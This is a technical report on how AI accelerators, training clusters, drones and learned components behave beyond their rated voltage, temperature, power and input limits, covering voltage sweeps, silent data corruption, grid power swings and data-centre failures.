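# Reliability of AI Hardware and Learned Systems Outside Their Rated Temperature, Power and Input Limits

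## What rated limits promise and how systems fail beyond them

Rated limits define the range of temperature, voltage, power, clock speed or input within which a maker or operator promises that a component will behave correctly. Every processor, memory chip and camera in an AI system has them. Operators cross them by accident, such as when a fan stops or a drone flies into air too cold for its battery. They also cross them on purpose, because a chip draws less power below its rated voltage and does more work above its rated clock speed.

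Reliability engineering studies how often parts fail, under which conditions, and how to find the weak ones before they do harm. It was developed for physical parts, but AI systems also contain learned components, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a network that finds obstacles in a camera image, a controller that steers around them, or a language model. These components have limits too, though rarely in the form of a chip's rated limits, and it isn't obvious how much of reliability engineering still works on them.

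### What a data sheet commits its maker to

*What's the big deal about ABSOLUTE MAXIMUM RATINGS?*, from Analog Devices, describes most of the numbers in a data sheet as "typical" values. They show how parts of that design usually perform, and a designer can expect to reproduce them within the recommended operating conditions. Minimums and maximums are stronger because the maker guarantees them, either by design or through exhaustive testing and analysis of manufacturing yield. Suppose a chip has a typical supply current of 2 mA and a maximum of 3 mA. The typical figure describes the middle of the population, so a designer who sizes a power supply for 2 mA will eventually get a part that draws more, though no part should draw more than 3 mA.

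The maker's guarantee applies only while supply voltage, temperature and load are all within their rated ranges. If any one of them is outside its range, the maker guarantees nothing, even if the other two are within theirs.

Data sheets also carry a separate table of absolute maximum ratings, beyond which the part may suffer permanent damage. Newcomers often misread these ratings as the limits of normal use. For one of its chips, Texas Instruments lists a 26 V supply and 150 °C at the silicon, and warns that these figures do not imply that the chip works under those conditions. Between the recommended conditions and the absolute maximum, the chip may lose some of its function and become less reliable. This range causes most of the difficulty in practice, because the part keeps running and has not burned out, but the maker no longer guarantees its output.

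AI accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic for large neural networks, enforce some of their own limits. NVIDIA's product brief for its H100 accelerator card (2022) gives thermal qualification temperatures of 87 °C for the processor and 95 °C for the memory. The card reports how many degrees remain before software starts to slow it down. Two degrees past that point, the hardware halves the clock speed, and at five degrees past it, the card shuts off. If its sensors work, an overheating H100 therefore slows down and then stops, which is much better than giving wrong answers.

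### Why there is margin

Margin is the distance between a device's operating point and the point where it starts to fail. Makers build it in because one rating has to cover many parts that are not identical. Papadimitriou, Chatzidimitriou and colleagues (2020) survey the reasons for voltage margin in *Exceeding Conservative Limits*. Transistor dimensions vary from chip to chip, and transistors age. Temperature and supply voltage change with the workload, and the voltage dips briefly when a chip suddenly draws more current (a voltage droop). Lower voltage slows circuits, and a signal that arrives after the clock tick gives a wrong result. Makers therefore add a fixed surplus to the voltage a chip would need in the best case.

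On several older NVIDIA processors with a nominal supply of 1.09 V, the voltage margin was as much as 20%. Variation between chips accounted for about 0.07 V of it and temperature for about 0.02 V, which left roughly 0.1 V for supply noise. Lefurgy, Drake and colleagues, in *Active Management of Timing Guardband to Save Energy in POWER7*, list much the same causes for the margin in an IBM server processor, and add random uncertainty and inaccuracy in the maker's own tests.

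Some processors do run correctly below their rated voltage, which tempts people to lower the supply. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested three X-Gene 2 server processors with a nominal supply of 980 mV. The most robust core of each chip ran ten test programs correctly down to between 860 and 900 mV, depending on the chip and the program. Finding 80 mV to spare on one chip shows a margin only for that chip, at its present age, running those programs. The rated voltage has to cover a worse chip, several years older, on a hot day, during a severe voltage droop. These processors are all old, and the figures should not be applied to current accelerators.

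### From a fault to an outcome

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) set the standard terms engineers use to separate the cause of a problem from its consequences. A fault is the cause, such as a defective wire. An error is the wrong value that the fault produces inside the system, and a failure is what the user sees when the system stops doing its job. Software engineers sometimes put the error before the fault. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), for example, follows a software standard in which a person's error leaves a fault in the code.

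Suppose that one wire in an arithmetic unit is stuck at 1. Whenever the correct value on that wire happens to be 1 anyway, the fault has no effect. When the correct value is 0 the result is wrong, and the consequences depend on where it goes:

- A built-in check flags the bad bit and repairs it, and the program carries on (a corrected error).
- The check flags the bad bit but cannot repair it, so the hardware reports an error that it could only detect.
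- The wrong number serves as a memory address or a loop counter, and the program crashes or hangs.
- The wrong number is an ordinary value in an ordinary calculation. It passes into the next step with no signal at all, which is silent data corruption.

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated an NVIDIA data-centre processor down to its logic gates. In each run they fixed one point in the circuit at 0 or 1, ran one of 63 small test programs, and compared the memory afterwards with that of a fault-free run. About 25,000 runs ended in silent corruption and about 28,000 in a detected error or a hang. The team had first screened out fault locations that the test programs could not reach, so these counts do not give a rate for a working cluster, but they do show that when a defect in the logic has any effect, a warning is only slightly more likely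 than silent corruption.

Memory handles errors better because it has error-correcting codes. The hardware stores a few check bits with each word of data and uses them to find and repair a single flipped bit when it reads the word back. If two bits have flipped, the hardware can detect the error but not locate the flipped bits, so it can only report the error.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines memory-error handling in 855 days of logs from Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 NVIDIA processors. Single-bit repairs are so routine that the system does not log them. For double-bit errors, the processors replace the faulty memory row with a spare, and two of the three models in Delta, the A100 and the H100, can also terminate the affected program before bad data spreads. These measures reduced the impact on applications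 about 70% of the time. In one case containment failed, and the errors continued for 17 days because no monitoring prompted anyone to reset the device. Even so, the memory went more than 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the processor hardware. Error-correcting codes protect stored data, but much of the logic that computes with the data has no equivalent protection.

### Faults that come and go

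Hardware faults differ in duration as well as effect. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes transient faults as brief events, often caused by particle strikes from cosmic radiation, that corrupt a value but leave the hardware intact. Permanent faults come from defects that factory tests missed, weak structures that fail early in a chip's life, or wear. Some permanent defects hold a point in the circuit at 0 or 1 under all operating conditions. Others slow a signal path slightly, so the signal arrives too late at some voltages or frequencies but on time at others. Tyagi and colleagues call these faults intermittent.

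A chip with an intermittent fault no longer works reliably across the full range its maker promised, even though the operator has done nothing wrong. It will pass a test run at a temperature where the fault doesn't appear. Running a healthy chip past its rated voltage or clock speed also produces late signals, so its failures can look the same from outside as those of a worn chip running within its limits.

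The labels vary between organisations. Engineers at Meta divide hardware errors in their data centres into static, transient and silent, and they class load-dependent faults such as overheating as transient. This scheme mixes cause with outcome. It is useful for deciding which machine to remove from a rack, but its "transient" category includes many faults that Tyagi and colleagues would call intermittent.

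### Limits for learned components

Developers of automated vehicles specify the conditions in which they intend their software to work, such as place, weather, light and speed. They call this specification an operational design domain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) note in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that the European aviation regulator now applies the idea to any AI-based system. A full description must list the parameters with their ranges and specify how the parameters constrain each other, such as the landing speed that a given visibility allows. The ranges can be easy to state, but Christensen and colleagues consider interactions that depend on something like weather almost impossible to define in advance. An expert may be confident about strong wind and poor light separately but have no idea about the two together.

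Their remedy is to construct the domain from recorded operation. Each recorded condition $x_i$ (a particular altitude, speed, temperature and so on) gets a bump-shaped function $\alpha_i$ that equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. A new condition $x$ then gets the score

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

One very close neighbour is enough to bring a condition's score near 1, and several moderately close ones add up. The condition counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold, which the method sets on held-out data so that it wrongly excludes only a chosen share of valid conditions. If examples known to lie outside the domain are available, the method also shrinks the bumps that reach too far. Experts don't have to guess at interactions between parameters. But the domain reflects only the conditions the system has already met,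 described by the parameters someone chose to record. If nobody logged glare, it won't account for glare off wet concrete. The method also doesn't establish that the learned component gives right answers inside the domain.

Most learned components have only an unwritten limit, set by their training data. They tend to work on inputs like those in that data and stop working somewhere past them, on out-of-distribution inputs. Khlaaf argued in 2023 that general-purpose models have no defined operating envelope and that they have too many possible uses for their risk to be tractably assessed.

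A chip's limits come from physics, and engineers can measure them. Voltage and temperature change a circuit's speed smoothly, so an engineer can lower the voltage in small steps until errors begin and then state how much margin there was. Camera images have no single quantity that an engineer can adjust in the same way to find where a network fails. A network that handles dusk and drizzle separately may fail on drizzle at dusk, or on a patterned tarpaulin in full daylight. Its output may go from right to badly wrong between two frames that look alike to a person. Such failure points exist before anyone finds them, and the network's specification does not indicate where to look.

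Chips of the same model differ slightly from one another, which is much of the reason their ratings include a margin. Copies of a trained network are identical, so an input that makes one copy fail will usually make them all fail. Khlaaf similarly notes that engineers can treat hardware failures as random and measure their rate, while software failures are systematic and go away only when someone changes the design.

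Meta's engineers point out that silent faults in chips also depend on the data, and that nobody can test every possible value. A multiplier that fails only for certain pairs of numbers is much like a neural network that fails only on certain inputs. But a chip tester can calculate the correct product, while a person has to decide whether a grey line in an image is a power cable.

### A training cluster and a drone

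This report uses two example systems to show how these limits combine. The first is a cluster that trains a language model on 10,000 accelerators. If it is built from DGX B200 systems, which hold eight accelerators each, it needs 1,250 of them. NVIDIA specifies a maximum of 14.3 kW per system, so the cluster draws up to 17.9 MW before cooling. The accelerators work in step, so one that slows down or stops can hold up all the others. Some will also be defective from the start or become defective later, perhaps ten of them at Meta's estimate of one silent fault per thousand devices.

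| Limit for the cluster | Value |
|---|---|
| Operating temperature | 10–35 °C |
| Relative humidity | 20–80%, without condensation |
| Electrical supply | 200–240 V AC, up to 14.3 kW per system |
| Power per accelerator | 1,000 W, or 800 W if two or three of a system's six power cables lose supply |
| Chip temperature | Slowdown and shutdown points in hardware (on the H100, 2 °C and 5 °C past the limit) |
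| Input to the trained model | Unwritten, set by the training text |

The other system is a drone that steers by camera, running a perception network and a learned controller on a small onboard processor. It is one machine rather than thousands, but nobody can pause it in mid-air to investigate an odd result. It also tends to reach several limits at once. On a cold, clear morning, the battery delivers less voltage, the motors lower the voltage further in a gust, and the low sun shines into the camera. The limits vary by drone model, so the table gives the source of each limit instead of a figure.

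| Limit for the drone | Who sets it | What form it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Processor temperature | Chip maker | A number in a data sheet |
| Processor supply voltage | Chip maker | A number, which a sagging battery can breach |
| Camera temperature and light level | Sensor maker | Numbers in a data sheet |
| Wind, rain and flying speed | Drone maker | Numbers in a manual |
| Scenes the network can interpret | Training data | Usually unwritten, at best an operational design domain |
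| Several of these at once | Often nobody | Usually none |

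## Finding a processor's voltage and power limits

A data sheet gives a chip's rated voltage but rarely its minimum voltage, which is the lowest supply voltage at which that particular chip still computes correctly at a given clock speed and temperature. Engineers have to find the minimum themselves. Power is also limited, and for a training cluster some of the limits come from the electricity grid.

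### Why low voltage makes signals late

A processor works in ticks of a clock. Between two ticks, signals travel through chains of logic gates, and at the next tick a small storage circuit (a flip-flop) captures whatever value has arrived. Gates switch more slowly at a lower voltage. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, write the delay $t_d$ of a gate and the condition for correct operation as

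$$t_d \propto \frac{V}{(V - V_{th})^{\alpha}}, \qquad t_d \le T_{clk} = \frac{1}{f}$$

where $V$ is the supply voltage, $V_{th}$ the threshold voltage at which a transistor starts to conduct, $\alpha$ a constant between 1 and 2, and $f$ the clock frequency. Every path through the chip has to meet the condition as a whole, so all the gates along it must finish within one clock period.

Suppose the threshold voltage is 0.35 V and $\alpha$ is 1.3. Lowering the supply from 1.031 V to 0.806 V then makes every gate about 32% slower. At 1980 MHz the clock period is 505 ps. A signal that used to take 380 ps now takes 500 ps and still arrives in time, but one that used to take 400 ps arrives about 20 ps late, so the flip-flop captures a wrong value.

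Errors rise steeply near the minimum voltage, partly because each further drop in voltage slows the circuit more. With the same constants, the formula gives a speed loss of 0.9% for a further 10 mV drop at 1.03 V, 1.6% at 0.81 V and 3.5% at 0.60 V. Errors also rise because more paths become late. At the minimum voltage, only the slowest path is ever late, and only when the numbers in the calculation send a signal down it. At a slightly lower voltage, many more paths are late, and ordinary numbers are enough to send signals down them.

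Omidi and colleagues summarise this growth as

$$P_{fault} \approx e^{-\beta (V - V_{min})}$$

where $\beta$ depends on the hardware. Taken literally, this gives a fault probability of 1 at $V_{min}$, which makes no sense for the lowest stable voltage. It works better as a growth law, in which every fixed step down in voltage multiplies the error rate by the same factor. If the factor were ten per 10 mV, a chip that makes one mistake a day would make one every minute and a half after a drop of 30 mV.

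### Voltage droop and weak memory cells

The transistors don't receive exactly the voltage that the regulator sends out. The wiring in between has some resistance $R$ and inductance $L$, so when the chip draws a current $I$, the transistors get

$$V_{chip} = V_{reg} - R I - L \frac{dI}{dt}$$

The last term causes voltage droop. A processor that uses 1,000 W at 0.8 V draws 1,250 A. If a tenth of that current switches on within 10 nanoseconds, through an inductance of only 4 picohenries, the supply dips by 50 mV. During the dip, signals that would otherwise be on time arrive late.

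The lowest voltage at which a graphics processor (GPU), the most common kind of AI accelerator, runs correctly depends on the program. For *Safe Limits on Voltage Reduction Efficiency in GPUs* (2015), Leng, Buyuktosunoglu and colleagues ran 57 programs on one GTX 680 card, rated at 1.09 V, at one clock speed and one temperature. Most programs needed about 0.93 V, but three ran correctly at 0.89 V and two needed 0.99 V. The team traced these differences mainly to voltage droops while code was running on the GPU.

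Leng and colleagues also predicted each program's minimum voltage from GPU activity counters, such as those for cache misses, with an average error of 0.5% and a worst error of 3%. At 0.93 V, a 3% error is 28 mV, which near the limit can make the difference between a run without errors and a useless one. They therefore paired the prediction with a hardware safeguard that would catch prediction errors.

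As supply voltage drops, on-chip memory often fails before logic does. Each memory cell stores its bit in a few of the chip's smallest transistors, whose electrical properties vary the most. Slow and fast gates along a logic path partly offset each other, but a single bad cell is enough to corrupt a bit, and even an 8 MB cache has 67 million cells.

Where memory has error correction, the errors it makes at low voltage can warn that the processor is nearing its limit. *Evaluating the effects of reducing voltage margins for energy-efficient operation of MPSoCs* (2022) describes how Bacha and Teodorescu lowered the voltage of an Intel Itanium server processor until its error correction began to report repairs. They then adjusted the voltage continually to keep the repair rate between two bounds. Average power fell by 20%, and the repairs added less than 1% to the running time.

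A cache's repair counter can warn of low core voltage only if the memory fails before the logic as voltage drops and both share a supply. On the X-Gene 2 server processor, the large outer cache has its own supply. Lowering only the core voltage does not affect that cache, so its repair counter will stay at zero while the cores make errors.

*Power and Accuracy of Multi-Layer Perceptrons (MLPs) under Reduced-voltage FPGA BRAMs Operation* (2020) reports experiments that lowered the supply voltage of only the on-chip memory in FPGAs, chips whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The memory's rated supply was 1 V. The first wrong bits appeared at 0.59 V on one board and 0.56 V on another, and both boards crashed below 0.54 V. Just before the crash, one board had 335 faulty bits per megabit and the other had 37. A small neural network lost 3.46% accuracy on the board with more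 faults and 0.28% on the other.

### The voltage sweep

To find a processor's minimum voltage, a tester fixes the clock, lowers the voltage one step at a time, and at each step runs a program with a known answer. The tester records the voltages at which the first wrong answer and the first crash occur, and repeats the sweep on other chips, at other temperatures and with other programs. The tester then sets the operating voltage a margin above the highest voltage at which any run failed. Most mistakes in this procedure make the chip look more reliable at low voltage than it is.

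It is hard to hold the clock fixed during a test because modern processors slow down when they get hot or reach a power cap. A slower clock gives late signals more time, so a tester who requests 1980 MHz without checking the actual speed may end up with the minimum voltage for 1800 MHz. Other work on the chip can also interfere. In *A System-Level Voltage/Frequency Scaling Characterization Framework for Multicore CPUs*, Papadimitriou, Kaliorakis and colleagues (2021) tested X-Gene 2 processors, whose eight cores share one supply. They moved all other software to cores outside the test and ran those cores at 300 MHz, so that any failure had to come from the test program. Leng and colleagues installed a second graphics card to drive the display and adjusted the fan so that every run started at 40 °C.

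A sweep can't locate the limit more finely than its voltage step, which was 5 mV on the X-Gene 2 and 12 mV on the GTX 680. The delivered voltage may also differ from the requested one. Resets after a failure can cause a worse error. In Leng and colleagues' experiments, a driver fault often led to an automatic hard reset of the card. If a reset restores the rated voltage and the test script carries on, the script will record every later run as a pass at a voltage the chip never received. The X-Gene 2 framework avoids this by reapplying the test settings after each restart.

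The known answer usually comes from the same chip, running the same program at its rated voltage. If the chip has a defect that already shows at that voltage, the known answer is wrong, and only a comparison with another chip would reveal it. The measured minimum voltage also depends on how strictly the tester compares the results. Leng and colleagues required integer results to match exactly but accepted floating-point results within 0.01% of the reference. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps its digits in 23 bits (the mantissa), and a flip in any one of the lowest ten changes the number by less than 0.01%, so their test ignored such flips in the final output. This tolerance is sensible for checking whether the output is still useful, but it gives a lower minimum voltage than a bit-for-bit comparison would.

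Errors near the limit are rare, so one clean run is weak evidence that a voltage works. Leng and colleagues counted a voltage as working only after 1,000 clean runs, but a program with a 0.3% chance of failing on each run would still pass that test about 5% of the time. At that failure rate, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators running the program once each would produce about 30 wrong answers.

Many people who undervolt a graphics card wait for a crash instead of checking the output against a known answer. This is a very poor test for AI work. Below the minimum voltage, 37 of the 57 programs tested mostly finished with wrong results, while the other 20 mostly crashed. The crashing programs had many branches and function calls, where a wrong value soon leads to an illegal memory address. Programs with fixed loops, such as the matrix multiplication that makes up most of the work in a neural network,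 tended to run to the end.

Crashes still happen often enough to make a sweep by hand impractical. Papadimitriou and colleagues wired a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, to the power and reset buttons of the server under test. If a program took more than twice its normal time, or the server stopped responding, the Raspberry Pi restarted the server and the sweep resumed where it had stopped. They stored the logs on another machine and handled files only after returning the processor to its rated voltage, because an undervolted processor can corrupt its own logs.

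The search for the minimum voltage has to be repeated across chips, programs and operating conditions. The three X-Gene 2 chips that Papadimitriou and colleagues compared had different minimum voltages, and on each chip the minimum also varied by about 3% between programs. These were single-core runs. With all eight cores busy, the chip draws more current and its voltage can droop further. Testing three chips at three temperatures with ten programs and 20 voltage steps, with 1,000 ten-second runs for each combination, would take about seven months of machine time. Testers save time by starting just above the expected limit, and they have to accept some gaps in coverage.

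The margin has to cover those gaps. Suppose a tester had swept the GTX 680 without the two most demanding programs, found that about 0.93 V was enough, and added 20 mV to get about 0.95 V. One of the omitted programs, a two-dimensional convolution, needed 0.99 V, and even at 0.967 V it gave silently wrong answers in 36 of 100 runs. The operating system usually crashed once the supply was around 50 mV (4–5% of the rated voltage) below a program's minimum, so at 0.95 V the machine would have been close to crashing. A sensible margin also allows for regulator error and for the heat and ageing that the rated voltage has to cover, though excess voltage speeds up ageing.

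### Running below the minimum on purpose

People accept these risks to save power. A chip's power is roughly

$$P = a\,C\,V^2 f + I_{leak} V$$

where $a$ is the share of the circuit that switches at each tick, $C$ its electrical capacitance, and $I_{leak}$ the current that leaks through whether or not the chip is working. The voltage enters the first term squared, so a 10% cut at the same clock speed saves 19% of the switching power. Neural networks also tolerate a certain amount of numerical noise, and several groups have therefore gone past the minimum voltage and let the errors happen.

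Early attempts used FPGAs. *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs* (2020) covers five image-recognition networks on three boards. The networks lost no accuracy down to an average of 570 mV. Below that, accuracy fell quickly, and the boards hung at 540 mV. This left operators a 30 mV range in which to trade accuracy for lower power, which is less than the 50 mV droop in the example above.

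In August 2026, Omidi and colleagues reported similar experiments on an NVIDIA RTX 3090. They lowered the supply voltage from 1.031 V to 0.806 V with the clock fixed at 1980 MHz, multiplied the same arrays of numbers a billion times, and compared the results bit by bit with those at the rated voltage. Nearly all the flipped bits were in the mantissa, mostly in its low-order bits, so the errors were tiny. A trained network's accuracy was almost the same at both voltages.

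Omidi and colleagues call 0.806 V the lowest stable voltage, meaning the lowest at which training reliably finished. But the chip was making arithmetic errors at that setting, so it was already below the minimum voltage for error-free operation. Their choice of setting also helps explain why the errors looked so harmless, because a voltage that often flipped high-order bits would probably have ruined the training run, and they would have rejected it. Some of the flips may also have had another source. GPUs can add up long sums in a different order from run to run, which changes the last few bits without any hardware fault. Omidi and colleagues don't describe comparing two runs at the rated voltage, which would have shown how many of the flips came from this.

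The claimed power savings need the same care. Here is what the squared voltage alone predicts, next to the figures in the paper:

| Network | Lowered voltage | Saving predicted by $V^2$ | Saving in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.806 V | 38.9% | 38.8% |
| VGG-6 | 0.837 V | 34.1% | 33.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.806 V | 38.9% | 38.8% |

Omidi and colleagues describe no way of measuring power, and the match is too close for a measurement. LeNet is a tiny network that would use little of an RTX 3090's capacity, yet its saving is identical to that of the much larger MobileNetV3. Real cards also use power for leakage, memory and voltage conversion, which doesn't fall with the square of the chip's voltage. Leng and colleagues did measure power, with resistors on each of the card's supply connections. Removing a voltage margin of about 20% saved at most 25% of the energy on one of their cards,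 where the square law predicts 36%. The 38.8% is almost certainly a calculation, and the saving measured at the wall socket would be smaller.

Omidi and colleagues' main claim is that networks trained at the low voltage and then run at the rated voltage better resisted adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to an input that make a network misclassify it. They think this is because the hardware errors act like the random noise that developers sometimes add in training. The gain was smaller for MobileNetV3 than for the simpler networks. The results come from one card and three small image networks, and the team calls them preliminary. They are weak evidence about how an H100 would behave when training a language model, where one bad value can spread to thousands of other processors.

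Fornt, Fontova-Musté and colleagues (2025), in *GAVINA*, designed an accelerator that undervolts only where errors do little harm. It multiplies numbers one pair of bits at a time. It uses 0.55 V for the most significant bits, which is enough for correct operation, and 0.35 V for the least significant, where it accepts late signals. The high-order bits need more protection because a carry must pass through the whole adder to reach them, which makes them the most likely to be late. On the RTX 3090, however, the flips were mostly in low-order bits, so a result from one circuit shouldn't be assumed to hold for another.

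The design never undervolts its memory or control logic, where a single error could ruin the whole calculation. It also protects signals that cross between these circuits and the undervolted ones. A flip-flop that receives a signal at the wrong moment can hover between 0 and 1. Fornt and colleagues estimate that the mean time between such failures is about a microsecond for an unprotected flip-flop and more than $10^{70}$ years with extra synchronising circuits.

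At the lowest voltage, power in the arithmetic core fell by a factor of up to 3.5, but efficiency for the whole accelerator improved by no more than 1.96 times, because the memories still drew their usual power. With negligible loss of accuracy on a small image task, the efficiency gain was up to 20%. These results are simulated, and nobody has made the chip. Simulating one image at gate level took about two hours, so Fornt and colleagues built a faster statistical model of the errors and checked it against the gate-level simulation on 30 images. They left out the design of the power supply, whose voltage would have to jump 200 mV within a fraction of a clock cycle.

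Reducing numerical precision saves far more. Going from 8-bit to 2-bit numbers made the same accelerator about 18 times more efficient. The errors from reduced precision are repeatable, so a developer can test for them once.

### Power swings in a training cluster

A GPU's power rating is a limit on its average power. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, explains that data-centre GPUs may exceed their rated power for about 50 milliseconds at a time, as long as the average over a second stays within it. On NVIDIA's GB200 systems, an operator can't set the ceiling for these peaks below 1.1 times the rating. A supply of exactly 1,000 W for each 1,000 W accelerator is therefore too small during the peaks. The power supplies in the rack normally absorb them, but in some designs they reach the building's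 supply.

Synchronised work causes a larger problem. In each training step, all the GPUs compute at close to rated power, then their power falls almost to idle while they exchange results. If the GPUs in a 10,000-GPU cluster drop from 1,000 W to 300 W, the site's load falls by 7 MW and rises again moments later, and this repeats for weeks. In ordinary data centres, the power swings of thousands of unrelated jobs average out.

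Choukse and colleagues recorded the power of a large training job on H100 racks and found that the swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz. Parts of the grid naturally oscillate in the same range. Below 1 Hz, regions joined by long transmission lines can oscillate against each other, and between about 1 and 2.5 Hz neighbouring power stations can do the same. A load that varies at the same frequency as one of these oscillations can amplify it. In January 2019, power swings of about 200 MW from a faulty generating unit in Florida set off an oscillation that stopped only after operators took the unit out of service. The swings of the largest training jobs could be larger.

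They also warn that repeated twisting could fatigue turbine shafts, but they report that shafts resonate at 7 Hz and above, well outside the measured range. Some risk remains because abrupt power swings also contain weaker components at multiples of their main frequency, but the paper's evidence is stronger for the grid's slow oscillations than for shaft damage.

Utilities respond with their own limits. They may cap how many megawatts per second a site can add or drop, how far its load can fluctuate over short periods, and how much of that fluctuation can fall within a frequency band such as 0.1 to 20 Hz. Choukse and colleagues tested three ways to meet such limits.

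Firefly is a program that watches each GPU and fills any drop in activity with pointless matrix multiplications. It slowed training by less than 5%, but it wastes energy and needs many CPU cores to read the GPU's activity every millisecond. It also shares the GPU with the real work, so a crash in Firefly can crash the training job.

A minimum power level built into the GPU can also reduce power swings. On the GB200, operators can set this floor at up to 90% of rated power and limit how fast power rises and falls. In a simulation on the recorded power trace, a 90% floor raised total energy use by 10.5%, or roughly 0.8 MW on a cluster that averages 8 MW. The feature also wears out with use, so the hardware keeps a lifetime counter. With the floor at 90% and peaks at 110%, power can still vary by 20% of the rating, so this feature can't meet the limit by itself if a utility allows a 100 MW job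 to vary by only 10 MW.

Batteries or capacitors in the rack avoid the waste, because they charge while the GPUs wait and discharge while the GPUs compute. They cost money and take up space that could hold computers. NVIDIA has since built capacitors into its GB300 racks. According to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, the capacitors fill about half of each power supply and store 65 joules per GPU. In a test that trained a language model on a GB200 rack, the new supplies cut peak demand from the grid by 30%.

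If a GPU's power swings 350 W either side of its average, 65 J of storage can fully smooth only cycles faster than about 2.7 Hz, which is near the top of the range that Choukse and colleagues measured. The changes in power when a whole job starts or stops are harder to smooth, so they recommend storage for the regular swings and GPU controls for the ramps at either end of a job. NVIDIA's design also combines the two, and its GPUs keep drawing power after a job stops while the load tapers off.

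### When the grid's voltage dips

On 10 July 2024 a lightning arrestor failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia, and about 1,500 MW of data-centre load disconnected from the grid. NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, reviewed the event in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. After a fault, automatic switches reconnect the line in case the fault has cleared, but this one had not. The switches at the two ends of the line tried three times each, and because their first attempts coincided, the area had six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and reduced the voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

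Data centres have batteries that can easily cover a 66-millisecond voltage dip. But many sites also counted dips, and typically three within one minute moved a site to its backup generators, where it stayed until a person switched it back. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand immediately left the grid and didn't return for hours.

The line protection and the data centres' controls all worked as designed, but in combination they caused a failure. It was a common-cause failure, hitting many sites at once because they used similar rules. Testing a site with one voltage dip at a time would never have found it. A useful test has to vary the depth, length and number of dips, just as a voltage sweep has to vary the program being run.

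Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* gives the number of data centres as 60. Its headline overstates the danger that evening. NERC found that surplus generation raised the grid's frequency only to 60.047 Hz and that voltage peaked at 7% above normal. Operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting equipment. NERC was concerned about what a larger loss would do.

A larger loss of load occurred on 22 July 2026. In its preliminary findings, the utility Dominion traced the fault to a conductor that had pulled out of its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let it overheat. According to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), about 3,800 MW moved to backup power, the most that PJM, the region's grid operator, had ever seen. Voltage dips caused the first 2,970 MW to switch. Losing that load raised the voltage, and about a minute later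 the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW to switch. Frequency reached 60.092 Hz. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, and the customers had moved back to the grid within half an hour.

Grid operators are now writing rules for how data centres must respond to voltage dips. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) proposes that large computing sites stay connected through brief voltage dips and return to at least 90% of their earlier power within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Texas has adopted a similar rule, but it exempts sites already running by 14 November 2025. *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that PJM filed its provisions with the federal energy regulator in November 2026. NERC expects to include minimum ride-through requirements in its standards in 2027.

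Dominion's rule is the most specific. Large customers must show that they can ride through at least six reconnection attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, which is close to what happened in July 2024. A site that still disconnects from the grid after three dips in a minute would fail.

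## Testing processors against heat, cold and ageing

A chip's minimum voltage depends on its temperature, so Leng and colleagues held their graphics card at 40 °C during their sweep. Some effects of temperature appear within seconds and disappear when the chip returns to its original temperature, while others are damage that builds up over years. An engineer can test in an afternoon whether a new chip works at 90 °C, but finding out whether it will still work after five years at that temperature requires either a five-year test or a model of how the chip ages.

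### What heat does at once

Electrons move less easily through hot silicon, so at the voltages most processors use under load, gates switch more slowly and signals can arrive too late for the clock tick. Leakage current also rises roughly exponentially with temperature. The extra leakage produces more heat, which increases the leakage further, and if the cooler can't keep up, the temperature climbs until something cuts the power.

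Main memory stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, and the charge drains faster when the chip is hot. The hardware rewrites every cell at least once every 32 or 64 milliseconds to restore the charge, and memory makers commonly require twice that rate above 85 °C. A cell that drains before it is rewritten returns a wrong bit, which error correction then has to fix.

Processors usually slow down (throttle) or shut off before heat causes errors, as the H100 does. The test log therefore needs the actual clock speed next to every temperature reading, as in a voltage sweep.

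Automatic shutdown was tested on a large scale on 7 May 2026, when several cooling units failed at the same time in one Amazon data centre in northern Virginia. Servers switched themselves off as they passed their temperature thresholds, according to Amazon's status updates, which the outage tracker Pingoru reproduces in *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The trouble began at 4:20 p.m. Pacific time, and cooling didn't return to its earlier capacity until 1:50 p.m. the next day. The updates describe servers and storage volumes going offline but no wrong results, so the shutdown seems to have worked. They give no cause for the cooling failure.

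Shutting down protects an overheating server but can cut off the people using it. InfoQ's *Coinbase Postmortem Reveals How a Localized AWS Failure Triggered a Multi-Hour Trading* (2026) describes such a failure at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that matched trades on five servers placed close together for speed. The system needed three of them to agree, and the overheating took out three. Coinbase had no automatic way to move the work elsewhere, so engineers had to change code and rebuild the group by hand. Bloomberg's *Coinbase Resumes Trading After Seven-Hour Exchange Outage* (2026) reports that transactions stopped for almost seven hours.

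Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* warns that redundant chillers give little protection when they share controls, pipes or a power feed, because a single fault can then disable them all. If the 10,000-accelerator training cluster, at 17.9 MW, stood in a hall holding 10,000 cubic metres of air and lost its cooling, the air would warm by about 1.5 °C every second. The metal in the racks would slow the warming, but operators would probably still have only minutes to react.

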